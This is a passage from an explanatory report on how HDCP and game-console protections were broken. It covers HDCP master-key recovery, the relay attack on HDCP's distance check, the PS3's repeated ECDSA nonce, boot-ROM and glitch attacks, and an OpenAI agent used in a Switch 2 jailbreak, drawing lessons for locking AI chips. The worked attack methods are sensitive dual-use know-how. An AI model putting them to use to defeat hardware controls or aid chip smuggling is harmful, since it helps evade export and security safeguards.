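In words, DCP added up the 20 columns of S that the ones in v_A picked out, and dropped anything beyond 56 binary digits. When player A and screen B are connected, they exchange public vectors. Each then adds up the 20 numbers in its own private key that the other's vector picks out. If S is symmetric, meaning that it reads the same along its rows as down its columns, both arrive at the same shared key K:

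K = v_B · u_A = v_A · u_B

The system can also use S for screens and its mirror image for players, which changes nothing important.

A table with two rows and two columns shows both the trick and its weakness. Let the rows of S be (3, 4) and (4, 7), and keep only the last digit of every result. Let the public vectors be v_A = (1, 1) and v_B = (1, 2), allowing a 2 because the example is so small. The private keys are then:

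u_A = (3 + 4, 4 + 7) = (7, 11), which becomes (7, 1)

u_B = (3 + 8, 4 + 14) = (11, 18), which becomes (1, 8)

The player computes v_B · u_A = 1×7 + 2×1 = 9. The screen computes v_A · u_B = 1×1 + 1×8 = 9. They now share the key 9 without having sent it over the cable.

Suppose an attacker opens both devices and reads out the two private keys. The public vectors show how DCP built them:

first column + second column = (7, 1)

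first column + 2 × second column = (1, 8)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (−6, 7), so the second column is (4, 7), since −6 and 4 are the same when only the last digit counts. Subtracting the second column from (7, 1) gives (3, 4), the first column. The attacker now has all of S and can compute the private key of any device, including devices that nobody has opened or that have not been made yet.

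The two devices have to be independent. If v_B had been (2, 2), its private key would have been double the first and revealed nothing new. The real table has 40 unknown columns, so an attacker needs 40 independent devices. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so the attacker can check for independence before opening any of them. In simulations by Crosby and colleagues, 40 random devices were all independent 29.5% of the time, and 50 random devices included 40 independent ones 99.9% of the time.

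### From the 2001 warning to the 2010 leak

Scott Crosby, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described the weakness on 9 May 2001 in a note, *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses*, in which he called himself unqualified to judge the cryptography. The full paper, written with Goldberg and others, followed later that year and estimated that someone with 40 keys could recover S in seconds on a desktop computer.

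An attacker could get the keys by taking apart 40 devices or 40 pieces of playback software, or by simply becoming a licensee. DCP sold manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, and at that rate the 40 pairs needed for the attack cost $64.

The attack made HDCP's revocation list useless. There are about 138 billion ways to place 20 ones among 40 digits, so a rogue device could adopt a new identity whenever DCP blocked the old one. It could even send the other device's public vector back to it, because the rules did not require a device to check whether the identity it received was its own. Crosby and colleagues recommended replacing HDCP with standard cryptography, which they thought would fit in under 30,000 gates.

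Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, had also found the flaw. He told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced IT person could recover the master key in about two weeks, but he refused to publish his method for fear of prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law against breaking copy protection. The warnings had no visible effect on the studios. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) observed that Hollywood was still relying on HDCP as planned.

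In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master table online. Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was genuine. The company was still investigating how anyone had obtained it, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. An insider could have leaked it, or someone could have carried out the attack from 2001.

Intel had no technical remedy for the devices already sold. Its spokesman told Dark Reading (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*) that using the key would require hardware, and that Intel would go to court if an unauthorised device appeared. According to TechSpot, Intel also told reporters that several hundred licensees would keep using the system. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten called HDCP "a dead letter" for security in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, but expected little change for consumers.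 He thought its main function had been to control which electronics companies could make compatible products.

The hardware requirement was easy to meet. In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany used the leaked key and a programmable circuit board costing about €200 to decrypt an HDCP link.

Film pirates had little use for such a board. A player outputs high-definition film uncompressed, at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 24 frames a second, or about 1.2 gigabits per second. The compressed version on a Blu-ray disc takes at most a thirtieth of that, and SlySoft's customers could copy it directly. This better option probably explains much of the nine-year gap between the warning and the leak, even though HDCP 1 was easy to break throughout.

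An intelligence service that read the 2001 paper could have obtained the table within weeks, nine years before anyone posted it. The scheme's flaw was mathematical, so better protection for the keys inside each device would only have made the first 40 harder to extract.

### Separate keys and revocation in HDCP 2

DCP had published a replacement, HDCP 2, two years before the leak. It uses standard cryptography and gives each screen its own unrelated private key, so extracting the keys of 40 screens reveals nothing about the key of any other. Each screen also has a certificate in which DCP signs the matching public key. DCP needs the signing key only to issue certificates and revocation lists, so no player or screen contains it.

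The *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) from Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), which sets out version 2.2, still gives every device the same secret 128-bit constant, used in encrypting the film. Someone who learned the constant would not have the key that a particular player and screen had agreed between them. To pose as a licensed screen, an attacker must also extract a screen's private key, and DCP can then revoke that screen.

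DCP revokes screens through signed lists that come with new films. The player checks DCP's signature, stores the list if it is newer than the one it has, and does not send protected content to any screen on it. This suits equipment that may never go online, because owners get the lists when they get new films. A player used only for old discs doesn't receive newer lists, so it keeps sending protected content to screens whose keys leaked later.

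The basic list must fit in about 5 kilobytes, including 4,720 bytes for device numbers, which is room for 944 devices at 5 bytes each. DCP can append extensions, but a player built for the basic list doesn't have to store them. The basic list is long enough to handle occasional thefts of single keys, but it would not help against a flaw that let people extract keys from every screen of a popular model. Even with enough room, DCP would have to choose between tolerating the leak and blacking out customers' televisions, much as under CSS.

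According to Crosby and colleagues, the HDCP 1 licence also let the US National Security Agency ask for a device's revocation, which gave the agency a formal role in deciding which consumer screens would work.

The move to separate keys matters more for AI chips than it did for films. A pirate can use the key from any one licensed screen to record any film, so a single stolen key is valuable until DCP notices the theft. A smuggler who has to account for 1,000 particular chips, each with its own key, needs all 1,000 keys. If nothing links those keys and no flaw allows them to be extracted in bulk, the smuggler has to attack each chip separately instead of relying on a class break.

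### The locality check

HDCP 2 also includes a distance test that works on the same principle as the signal-delay method for chips. It is meant to stop people from sending a protected picture over the internet to a distant screen. Digital Content Protection LLC included the test in version 2.0, in October 2008.

The player sends the screen a random number and times the reply, which the screen computes using the key they have just agreed on. The 2012 specification gives the screen 7 milliseconds to reply. Signals in fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the screen can be at most 200 × 7 / 2 = 700 km away over fibre.

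The 7-millisecond limit is a loose test of whether a screen is local. London and Paris are about 340 km apart, so a signal on a perfectly straight fibre could make the round trip in 3.4 milliseconds, leaving 3.6 for computing the answer. DCP allowed so much time because the screen's electronics are slow. Some later limits are longer. Gupta (2021), in the Linux patch *drm/hdcp*, raised the time allowed over DisplayPort, a type of computer display cable, from 7 to 16 milliseconds to match an official correction. The same file gives 20 milliseconds for HDMI, the usual television cable, and Lee (2021), in *Enabling Faster, More Secure Content with HDCP 2.x*, confirms that figure for HDCP 2.3.

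| Connection | Time limit | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General specification, 2012 | 7 ms | 700 km | 1,050 km |
| DisplayPort, since the correction | 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km |
| HDMI | 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The extra distance hardly matters for a cable a few metres long, but it would matter a great deal for a chip near a border, because each millisecond allowed for computing a signature adds 100 km to the radius in which the chip might be. A regulator that wants a tight bound therefore needs chips that respond quickly and predictably.

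If the check fails, the player may repeat it with new random numbers, up to 1,024 times in all. Retries do not weaken the distance bound, because a screen 3,000 km away will miss a 7-millisecond deadline every time. They help nearby screens on busy networks, which need only one quick reply to pass. A chip verifier could allow repeated attempts for the same reason.

Microsoft's *Proximity Detection*, part of a system for sending protected media to other devices, uses the same 7-millisecond limit and also makes the challenge expire after three steps through a network. A cheat could get around the step limit with a relay that resends the challenge with a new step count.

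### The flaws of 2012

In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green published *Reposted*, an analysis of version 2.1, in Cryptography Engineering. He found two serious flaws that could be exploited without opening a device.

The first exposed the master key that a player and screen agree on. To save time at later connections, they reuse this key, and because some screens have nowhere safe to keep it, the screen encrypts it and asks the player to store the result. The screen does this by combining the key K with a scrambling value P, using an operation called XOR that cancels itself out when repeated. The value P depended on a secret in the screen and on a number that the player chose. Players did not have to prove who they were, so an attacker could pose as one, choose the same number again, and submit the stored result as though it were a new key. The screen would then compute:

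P XOR (P XOR K) = K

It would return the original key, which the attacker could use to decrypt recordings of earlier sessions. Martin Kaiser confirmed this flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

The second flaw defeated the locality check, and Green credits Alon Ziv of the company Discretix with finding it earlier. Slow screens could use a version of the check in which they computed the answer before the timer started. The screen reported that it was ready, the player started the timer and sent half of the expected answer, and the screen replied with the other half. The two devices agreed on which version to use through messages that an attacker could alter.

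Green imagined a player in New York, a screen in China and an attacker sitting beside the player. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker alters the messages so that the player uses the slow version and the screen uses the ordinary one.
2. The player sends its random number and waits, with no timer running.
3. The attacker forwards the number to China, and the screen sends back the complete answer.
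4. The attacker tells the player that the screen is ready. The player starts its timer and sends the first half of the answer.
5. The attacker immediately replies with the second half, and the player accepts that the screen is nearby.

The attacker did not need to steal a key, because the player started its timer only after revealing everything needed to work out the reply. A chip verifier could make the same mistake if it let slow chips prepare their signatures in advance, or if it subtracted a chip's self-reported computing time from the delay.

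Green took his post down for about three weeks while DCP prepared version 2.2. The new version mixed a random number from the screen into the scrambling value, so the attacker could no longer make P repeat. It also made the two versions of the locality check produce different answers, so the reply from China would be wrong. Green said these changes appeared to fix the flaws "at least in new devices". The specification still required version 2.2 equipment to work with versions 2.0 and 2.1.

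### HDCP in 2025 and 2026

DCP has kept revising the system. Version 2.3, released for HDMI in 2018, requires a hardware root of trust, according to the chip-design company Synopsys. In July 2021 DCP ordered another change to the locality check and gave suppliers up to 18 months to comply.

The broken first version of HDCP is still in use alongside the second. Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide* (1 December 2025) describes a design that supports both HDCP 1.3 and HDCP 2.3, fifteen years after the master key became public. Converters let a player with the new version feed a screen that has only the old one. Studios can mark a film as "Type 1", which forbids equipment from passing it on to HDCP 1 devices, but a film without that mark may be sent over a link that anyone with the leaked master key can decrypt. Chip regulators would face a similar choice about whether to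 exempt older processors that lack a new check, and each exemption would give smugglers a reason to prefer those processors.

The locality check has also spread to devices that send HDCP 2.3 content over ordinary computer networks, where packets can easily cross an ocean. *HKEP Capability* (2026), a draft from the professional video industry alliance AIMS, sets out tests for these devices. A device must retry with a fresh challenge after a wrong answer and close the connection if the reply is late. The tests leave HDCP's cryptography to DCP's own certification, so passing them shows only that a device runs the timer correctly, as the player in New York would have done in Green's example.

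## How game consoles check their software and how the checks were broken

Unlike a film lock, a console lock has to stop the owner from running software that the maker has not approved, because a console that runs anything will also run pirated games. An AI chip that shut itself down abroad would need the same kind of lock.

### From power-on to game

An attack that lets the owner run unapproved software is called a jailbreak. Hackers have found weaknesses at every stage between power-on and play:

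1. The processor runs the boot ROM. Andrew "bunnie" Huang read the first Xbox's secrets at this stage, and several groups found a mistake in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM.
2. A bootloader loads the rest of the system. On the Xbox 360, an electrical pulse made the processor accept a bootloader that it should have refused. On the PlayStation 3 (PS3), hackers learned to forge the signatures that protect this stage.
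3. The operating system takes over. Its core is the kernel, and on some consoles a smaller program with higher privileges, the hypervisor, polices the kernel. The 2026 jailbreaks of the PlayStation 5 (PS5) and Switch 2 exploit mistakes in the operating system.
4. The console checks the game's signature and starts it. Owners of the first Xbox and the Wii took control from inside genuine games, using doctored save files.
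5. If the game is on a disc, the drive checks that the disc is an original. Owners of the first PlayStation and the Xbox 360 fooled this check.

An attacker who breaks a check early in the boot process controls everything that loads afterward. Early breaks are also the hardest to repair, because an update can replace the operating system but not the boot ROM.

### Modchips

The first PlayStation had only the disc check. Sony encoded a signal in a wobble near the inner edge of each disc, which ordinary CD writers could not reproduce, and the drive checked for that signal. If the drive found it, the processor ran whatever was on the disc. A modchip soldered to the circuit board supplied the expected signal instead. Prado writes in *Breaking the console* that dozens of designs appeared within a year of the launch, many needing only a few wires. Some owners ran copies without a chip by starting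 an original disc and quickly swapping in the copy.

Each console needed its own modchip, but this did little to protect Sony because installation was cheap and repair shops could do it for people who didn't know how to solder.

### The first Xbox and its open bus

Microsoft launched the Xbox in November 2001 with a much more ambitious design. A hidden 512-byte boot block in one of the console's support chips decrypted the bootloader. The bootloader decrypted the kernel, and the kernel checked the signatures on games. Microsoft also put a decoy boot block, with plausible code and the wrong keys, in an ordinary memory chip.

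The decoy confused Huang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, until he noticed that overwriting part of it had no effect on the console. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how he then looked for the real code. Opening the support chip would have required specialist equipment, including an electron microscope. But the processor was a separate chip, so the code had to travel to it over a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Microsoft had not encrypted this traffic and relied on its speed to keep people from reading it.

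The bus had only ten signals, whereas tapping the main memory would have required connecting to 128 data pins. A commercial analyser for the bus cost more than $25,000. Huang built his own tap from a $33 circuit board and a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. He put the price of a suitable replacement chip at about $50.

Every Xbox contained the same secret key, so reading it from one console was enough. The cipher was symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. Anyone who had the key could write a new bootloader and encrypt it so that the console would accept it. The console's only other check was for a fixed 32-bit number near the end of the decrypted code.

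Huang's memo is dated 26 May 2002, six months after the Xbox launched, and modchips for the console went on sale at about the same time. Microsoft put a different boot block in later units, and hackers defeated that one too.

Xbox owners soon no longer needed a modchip. Several games, including *MechAssault* and *Splinter Cell*, failed to check the length of the data in a saved game, so a doctored save could overwrite part of the program and take it over. Xbox games ran with the kernel's full privileges, so taking over one game gave control of the whole console. Owners of Nintendo's Wii exploited a similar weakness by giving the hero's horse in a *Zelda* game an extremely long name. Signature checks did not stop these attacks because the games were genuine and correctly signed, and a signature check does not detect programming mistakes.

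Huang recommended that Microsoft use digital signatures from the first stage. The console would then hold only a public key, which can't be used to forge signatures. The next generation of consoles relied heavily on signatures.

### The Xbox 360

Hackers first broke the Xbox 360's security at the disc drive. Within about six months of the console's launch in November 2005, they had rewritten the drive's firmware to report copied discs as genuine. The copied games still carried Microsoft's signature, so the rest of the console accepted them. The hack allowed piracy but did not let hobbyists run their own programs.

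Running unapproved software took longer. In early 2007 an anonymous hacker published a flaw in the hypervisor, which Microsoft had already patched. A patch is of limited use if owners can reinstall the old software, so Microsoft had also built fuses into the processor. These are tiny links that a console can burn but never restore. An update burns another fuse, and at each start-up the console applies a rule like this:

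start only if software version ≥ number of burned fuses

If an update has burned a fifth fuse, version 4 will no longer start. This rule works only if every stage of start-up enforces it, and some stages on the Xbox 360 did not. In 2009 hackers got the vulnerable kernel running again. According to Prado, they exploited weak protection against downgrades, unverified software on a helper chip, and a debugging port that stayed on briefly during start-up. Microsoft blocked this method with another update.

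Two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros published the reset glitch, an attack on the Xbox 360, in 2011. Before the console starts the next bootloader, it computes the bootloader's hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and compares it with the expected value. The attack sent a very short pulse down the processor's reset line at the moment of comparison, which made the processor continue as if the hashes had matched. The weakness was in how the processor responded to the pulse, so no software update could fix it, and Microsoft had to change the hardware in later models.

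One discovery made the glitch possible on many console models, but using it required soldering a small board into each console. This kind of per-device attack would appeal more to a chip smuggler than to a gamer. Modifying a thousand processors is tedious, but advanced AI processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a smuggler could afford to pay a technician to do it.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

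Sony signed the PS3's software with a standard method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). Sony held a private key, d. To sign a file, it computed a number z from the file's contents and chose a secret number k. A calculation on the curve turned k into another number, r, from which nobody can feasibly work back to k. The signature consisted of r and a second number, s:

s = (z + rd) / k

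All the arithmetic is modulo the group order, a large public number at which results wrap around, as hours do on a clock. An outsider knows z, r and s, so one signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which is not enough to find either.

The method is safe only if k is unpredictable and different each time. In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow revealed at a conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same k for every signature. Two signatures with the same k also have the same r, and they give two equations with the same two unknowns:

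s1 = (z1 + rd) / k

s2 = (z2 + rd) / k

Subtracting the second from the first removes rd, which leaves s1 − s2 = (z1 − z2) / k. The attacker rearranges this to find k, then puts k back into the first equation to find the private key:

k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2)

d = (s1k − z1) / r

Small numbers show how little work this takes. Let the group order be 23, the private key 7, the repeated k 3, and r 5. Two files with z1 = 10 and z2 = 4 get these signatures:

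s1 = (10 + 5×7) / 3 = 15

s2 = (4 + 5×7) / 3 = 13

The attacker sees 10, 4, 5, 15 and 13. Dividing 10 − 4 by 15 − 13 gives k = 3, and (15×3 − 10) / 5 gives d = 7. Sony's real numbers had nearly fifty digits, but a computer still does the arithmetic instantly.

In January 2011, the American hacker George Hotz published one of Sony's private keys. Anyone could then sign a program, and a PS3 would accept it as Sony's own. This was a clear example of a class break, since the hackers did not need physical access to the consoles it opened.

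Sony could not simply make every PS3 reject the old key, because games already sold depended on signatures made with it. It issued an update with new keys and proper random numbers, and made the consoles recognise older software separately. Owners who declined the update could still run unauthorised software. The code that handled the earliest stages of startup was built into the hardware and still trusted the old key, so someone with the right equipment could put old firmware back on an updated console. Sony fixed this only in later models.

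The same mistake would defeat a location check. If an AI chip used ECDSA to sign its replies to a landmark and ever repeated k, the chip's holder could compute its private key from the two replies that shared it, without opening the chip. A computer next to the landmark could then answer in the chip's place.

### Did removing Linux provoke the attack?

The PS3 resisted hackers for more than three years, much longer than the Xbox. Some of the hackers attributed this to Sony letting owners install the free operating system Linux when the console launched in November 2006, so people who wanted to run their own programs had no need to break anything. Sony left the feature out of a slimmer model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles through an update on 1 April 2010. fail0verflow argued in its talk that removing Linux turned skilled hobbyists against the console, and the group said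 it aimed to get Linux running on every PS3 again.

Two readers who commented on *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (2011), a short post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, found this persuasive. One called official Linux support the console's best security feature. The other thought that many capable people had held back on ethical grounds and felt free to attack once Sony took away something they had paid for. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost online play and new games.

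The order of events only partly supports this. Hotz announced in January 2010 that he had gained access to the PS3's protected memory, after Sony dropped Linux from the slim model but before it removed Linux from existing consoles. He had started from Linux, and Sony cited security when it withdrew the feature. So Linux may have kept hobbyists content but also made it easier for them to attack the console. The first jailbreak for ordinary owners, in August 2010, was a USB stick that people sold for profit, and pirates would have wanted one whatever Sony did about Linux.

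Removing Linux probably attracted some capable attackers and sped up the break, but the signature flaw already existed. For chipmakers, this suggests that legitimate users who have what they want are less likely to help break a lock. Satisfying those users would not discourage smugglers, who want what the lock forbids.

### The Switch's boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch, launched in March 2017, used an Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1. The processor's boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data from a computer over USB. The boot ROM didn't check the length of one kind of message, so an overlong message could overwrite its working memory and make it run the sender's code before the first signature check.

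Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed the flaw in April 2018. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* described the mistake as so obvious that several people had found it independently. The fail0verflow group had hesitated to publish for fear of helping pirates, but it expected others, perhaps modchip sellers, to publish the flaw anyway.

Nintendo had sold well over ten million consoles by then and could not repair any of them. Its anti-downgrade fuses didn't help, because an owner who controlled the processor from the start could skip the code that counted them. The company could only put corrected chips in new consoles, which protected those consoles for a while. In 2020, Team Xecuter began selling a modchip that broke into them by glitching. The original attack was a class break that needed only a cable, but this one required soldering a chip into each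 console.

IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* reports that early "unpatchable" Switch and PS3 models became sought after second-hand. A boot ROM flaw in an AI processor could create a similar market, with smugglers paying extra for units made before the flaw was fixed.

### The PlayStation 5 and the leaked keys

The PS5, on sale since November 2020, has every protection described so far, including a hypervisor. Hackers published a kernel exploit for older firmware in October 2022 and later a hypervisor exploit for the earliest versions. Sony's updates fixed these vulnerabilities, so people who wanted a jailbreak had to find a console without the updates.

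*PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) reports that somebody published the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys on 31 December 2025, and calls the leak a hardware problem that Sony could not patch. TechSpot, drawing on the blog, reported that one well-known hacker had posted information about the keys and a second had corroborated it. Notebookcheck judged that Sony would have to redesign the console or recall existing ones, and thought a recall very unlikely.

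The PS5 leak was less serious than the PS3's. Gfinity Esports' *The PS5 Inches Closer to a Full Jailbreak* explains that the keys let people decrypt and study the early boot code but not run unsigned software. TechSpot described them as the keys that verify the bootloader's signature. Forging that signature would require Sony's private signing key, and none of these reports suggested that it had leaked. Studying the boot code may still help hackers find a flaw in it.

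In May 2026, Notebookcheck's *Insider thinks the PlayStation DRM may brick jailbroken PS5s to counter piracy* still described PS5 piracy as in its infancy. That changed in September because of ordinary programming mistakes. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, reported that a hacker called Jordy had found two flaws in which the system keeps using memory after releasing it. Jordy reported them to HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for such finds, and learned that someone else already had. With no payment coming, Jordy announced that the attack would go public.

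A jailbreak called Relapse followed at the end of the month. It worked on firmware 7.00 to 13.60 and on the upgraded PS5 Pro, as Antipov reported in *PS5 взломали почти до самой свежей прошивки* (2026). TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) added that it took less than a minute and ran pirated copies of games released that month. Only version 14.00, about two weeks old, was safe, and most consoles in shops had older firmware.

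Sony responded with frequent updates and required them for going online. By 15 October, PS5 owners could not use the PlayStation Network without firmware that blocked Relapse (Guyot, *À un mois de GTA VI, Sony place les possesseurs de PS5*, 2026). A developer demonstrated an attack on version 14.10 without releasing it, and Sony issued version 14.20. Within hours, hackers were running code on 14.20 too, though only with the privileges of an ordinary program (Harper, *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, 2026).

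*Grand Theft Auto VI* (GTA 6) was released on 19 November. Two days earlier, Sony had issued another security update that players had to install before they could play the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *Sony issues mandatory PS5 update to play GTA 6*. Echo Stretch, who makes videos about PlayStation hacking, had told followers to buy the game because the prospects for copying it looked poor, Parreno reported in *Hacker Confirms GTA 6 Won't Be Dumped On PS5's Latest Firmware* (2026). About six days after release, a hacker called Sventek posted a working copy for jailbroken consoles, PlayGround.ru reported in *В сеть утекла расшифрованная PS5-версия GTA 6*.

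Everyone who had stayed on old firmware could play one person's copy of a game, even if they couldn't break the new version themselves. A location lock on AI chips would be less exposed to this kind of sharing, because there is no equivalent of a game file to pass around and each smuggled chip would still need a working attack.

### The Switch 2 and an AI system's part in breaking it

Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025. A day later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*, a hacker got a small piece of code running on it, but the code could do little more than draw a pattern on the screen. In July 2026 another developer revealed an exploit for all firmware versions. Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* noted that the exploit stayed inside an app's sandbox, a walled-off area from which a program cannot reach the rest of the system.

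In October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid published what he believed to be the first real jailbreak of the Switch 2. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) describes how he connected the console to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which could send controller inputs and see the screen. When Codex crashed the console, a gadget made for flicking light switches pressed the power button. Codex found a way in through the web browser, but this was too limited to run hobbyists' programs. The final version started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool sold for the original Switch.

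Hajhamid says that Codex did not achieve the goal he set it and that the jailbreak took substantial effort over about two weeks, though news coverage gave Codex most of the credit. Codex did make his demonstration, a version of *Mario Kart World* with new characters, in a day.

Even so, two weeks is very little time for one person to break a current console from a company with decades of experience. It took hackers years to get comparable control of the PS3. If AI agents make this work much easier, the older consoles' records will overstate how long a similar lock on an AI chip would last. Makers can use the same agents to look for mistakes before shipping, but they can't patch a flaw in the boot ROM of a chip that has already been made.

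To use the jailbreak, owners needed a computer and had to repeat the process after every restart, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026). SmileBASIC 4 quickly disappeared from the American and European online shops, which shut out anyone who had not already bought it. A firmware update on 10 November, less than three weeks after the public announcement, closed the hole in the operating system, according to Doolan's *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (2026). Hackers can still run code inside SmileBASIC, but that code can no longer reach the rest of the system.

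### Bans and lawsuits

Console owners can refuse updates, so makers limit what an outdated console can do. An outdated PS5, for example, cannot go online or play the newest games. In November 2009 Microsoft went further and banned modified Xbox 360s from its online service. Press reports put the number at up to a million. A ban punishes the owner even when the maker cannot repair the console, and it works because most people bought the machine partly to play with friends.

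Nintendo's terms for the Switch 2 go further. According to scudo005's *Switch 2 things that happened*, the company reserves the right to make the device of someone who breaks the rules "permanently unusable in whole or in part". Some people propose this kind of permanent disabling for AI chips. But a console that stays offline cannot receive the command to disable it. Jailbreakers routinely advise one another to disconnect their consoles, and a smuggler's data centre could likewise run AI chips without a connection to their maker.

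Lawsuits have stopped sellers more effectively than they have stopped the spread of information. Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 and settled within a few months, but the key remained online. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of Team Xecuter, to 40 months in prison. Harper reports that Overdrive, a tool that gave PS5 owners an imitation of Sony's shop with every game free, was removed within 24 hours of its appearance after a legal demand. A chip exporter could hope for similar results against a firm that sold unlocking kits in the United States or Europe, but not against one that a hostile government protected.

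### How long each console held

The table measures each console from its first sale. It leaves out exploits that never got beyond a single app.

| Console | First public break | Usable by ordinary owners | Units affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (Nov 2001) | 6 months | About 6 months, with a modchip | All early units; hackers also broke the revised ones | New boot block in later units only |
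| Xbox 360 (Nov 2005) | About 6 months for copied discs, 15 for unapproved software | About 6 months for copied discs, 45 for unapproved software | Many models, until Microsoft changed the hardware | Updates for the 2009 attack; new hardware for the glitch |
| PS3 (Nov 2006) | 38 months | 45 months | All early models on old firmware | Partial, through new keys; full only in later models |
| Switch (Mar 2017) | 13 months for the boot ROM flaw | 13 months | All units with the original boot ROM | New units only |
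| PS5 (Nov 2020) | 23 months, on old firmware | 70 months for nearly all firmware | Firmware up to 13.60 | Updates from 14.00 |
| Switch 2 (Jun 2025) | 16 months | 16 months, for owners of SmileBASIC 4 | Consoles without the November 2026 update | Update in under three weeks |

Newer consoles did not consistently take longer to break than older ones. The Switch was broken sooner than the PS3, despite the industry's ten more years of experience, because its code did not check the length of one message. Console makers did get better at recovering from software mistakes. In 2026, Sony and Nintendo could close holes within weeks, at least on consoles whose owners accepted the update, but the 2018 boot ROM flaw is still open on every original Switch.

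The first column may make all the consoles look more secure than they were, because it counts only public breaks. Several people knew about the Switch flaw before anyone published it, and someone else had reported the PS5 flaws before Jordy found them.

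## The Xbox One, which lasted twelve years

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a lock can hold even when the owner has physical access to the machine. Microsoft released the console in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, with an attack that worked only on the earliest model. The PS3 held for 38 months and the Nintendo Switch for 13. But a lock can also last because few people want to break it, and people who follow console hacking disagree about how much of the Xbox One's record is due to Microsoft's engineering.

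### A console designed against its owner

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped design the console with the chipmaker AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He explained the team's reasoning publicly in 2019. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) recounts that the team assumed the owner might attack the console with any available tool, to play pirated games or cheat online. People who secure PCs, by contrast, normally assume that the owner is on their side. Because Microsoft sold the hardware at a loss, piracy threatened the whole business.

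The team also assumed that an attacker could read or change the signals on every pin of the processor and replace any other part with an imitation. It therefore trusted only the processor chip, whose 28-nanometre features are too small to alter at a price a pirate would pay. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) lists data from flash storage, the hard drive and even the main memory as untrusted.

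Microsoft changed the architecture instead of trying to armour the circuit board. It left the board open to modchips and tried to make sure that the processor did not have to trust anything on it. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) regard security architecture and implementation errors as the root causes, and complain that researchers rarely discuss them but keep proposing ways to detect tampering.

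The team defended only against attacks that would cost a pirate no more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Microsoft could therefore set aside invasive attacks on the silicon itself, which need the equipment that chipmakers use to analyse their own products and would cost thousands of dollars.

For AI chips the limit would have to be much higher. If a smuggled processor is worth $30,000 to its buyer, an attack has to cost more than that per chip to not be worthwhile, which is fifty times Microsoft's figure. The cost of research per device is also small when many people use the same method. If a team spends $300,000 finding a method and 10,000 owners use it, the research adds only $30 per unlocked device. A limit like Microsoft's therefore protects the maker only against attacks that cost money for each device.

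### Keys that disappear and games in separate compartments

Huang had read the first Xbox's secrets from an unencrypted bus. The Xbox One's processor decrypts a game internally and encrypts it again with a different key before writing it to main memory, so someone who taps the memory sees only encrypted data.

A small security processor inside the main chip starts before anything else. It runs the boot ROM, checks and decrypts the next stage, and uses fuses to block old software. Each stage of start-up can access only the keys it needs, and loses access to them when it ends. The most important key, a global one, is accessible only to the boot ROM, so a hacker who later takes over the operating system can't get it.

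Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), which reproduces the summary of the talk announcing the 2026 break, adds that the keys change between software versions. Breaking one version therefore doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next.

Microsoft also separated games from the rest of the system. The hypervisor runs games in one virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and apps in another, while a host system controls both. A modified saved game gave the owner of a first-generation Xbox control of the entire console, but the same attack on an Xbox One would give control of only the virtual machine that runs games. Updates replace the whole partition that holds the system software, so restarting the console should also remove any changes an attacker has made.

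As mike_hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, explains, the Xbox One uses attestation when it connects to Microsoft's servers. Microsoft can therefore fix almost any software flaw with an update and refuse online service to consoles that lack it.

### The limited break of 2024

An attack in 2024 tested the compartments. Emma Kirkpatrick had found a flaw in the Windows kernel, part of which the Xbox shares. One operation failed to lock an object while working on it, so a program that interfered at the right moment could gain full privileges. According to the Zero Day Initiative (2024), a security-research programme, Microsoft learned of the flaw on 28 March and the public advisory followed on 12 June.

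Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt turned the flaw into an Xbox exploit called Collateral Damage, which Packet Storm's *CVE-2024-30088* (2024) lists under 22 July. Owners started it from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store. It worked on the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series consoles, but only on three versions of the system software.

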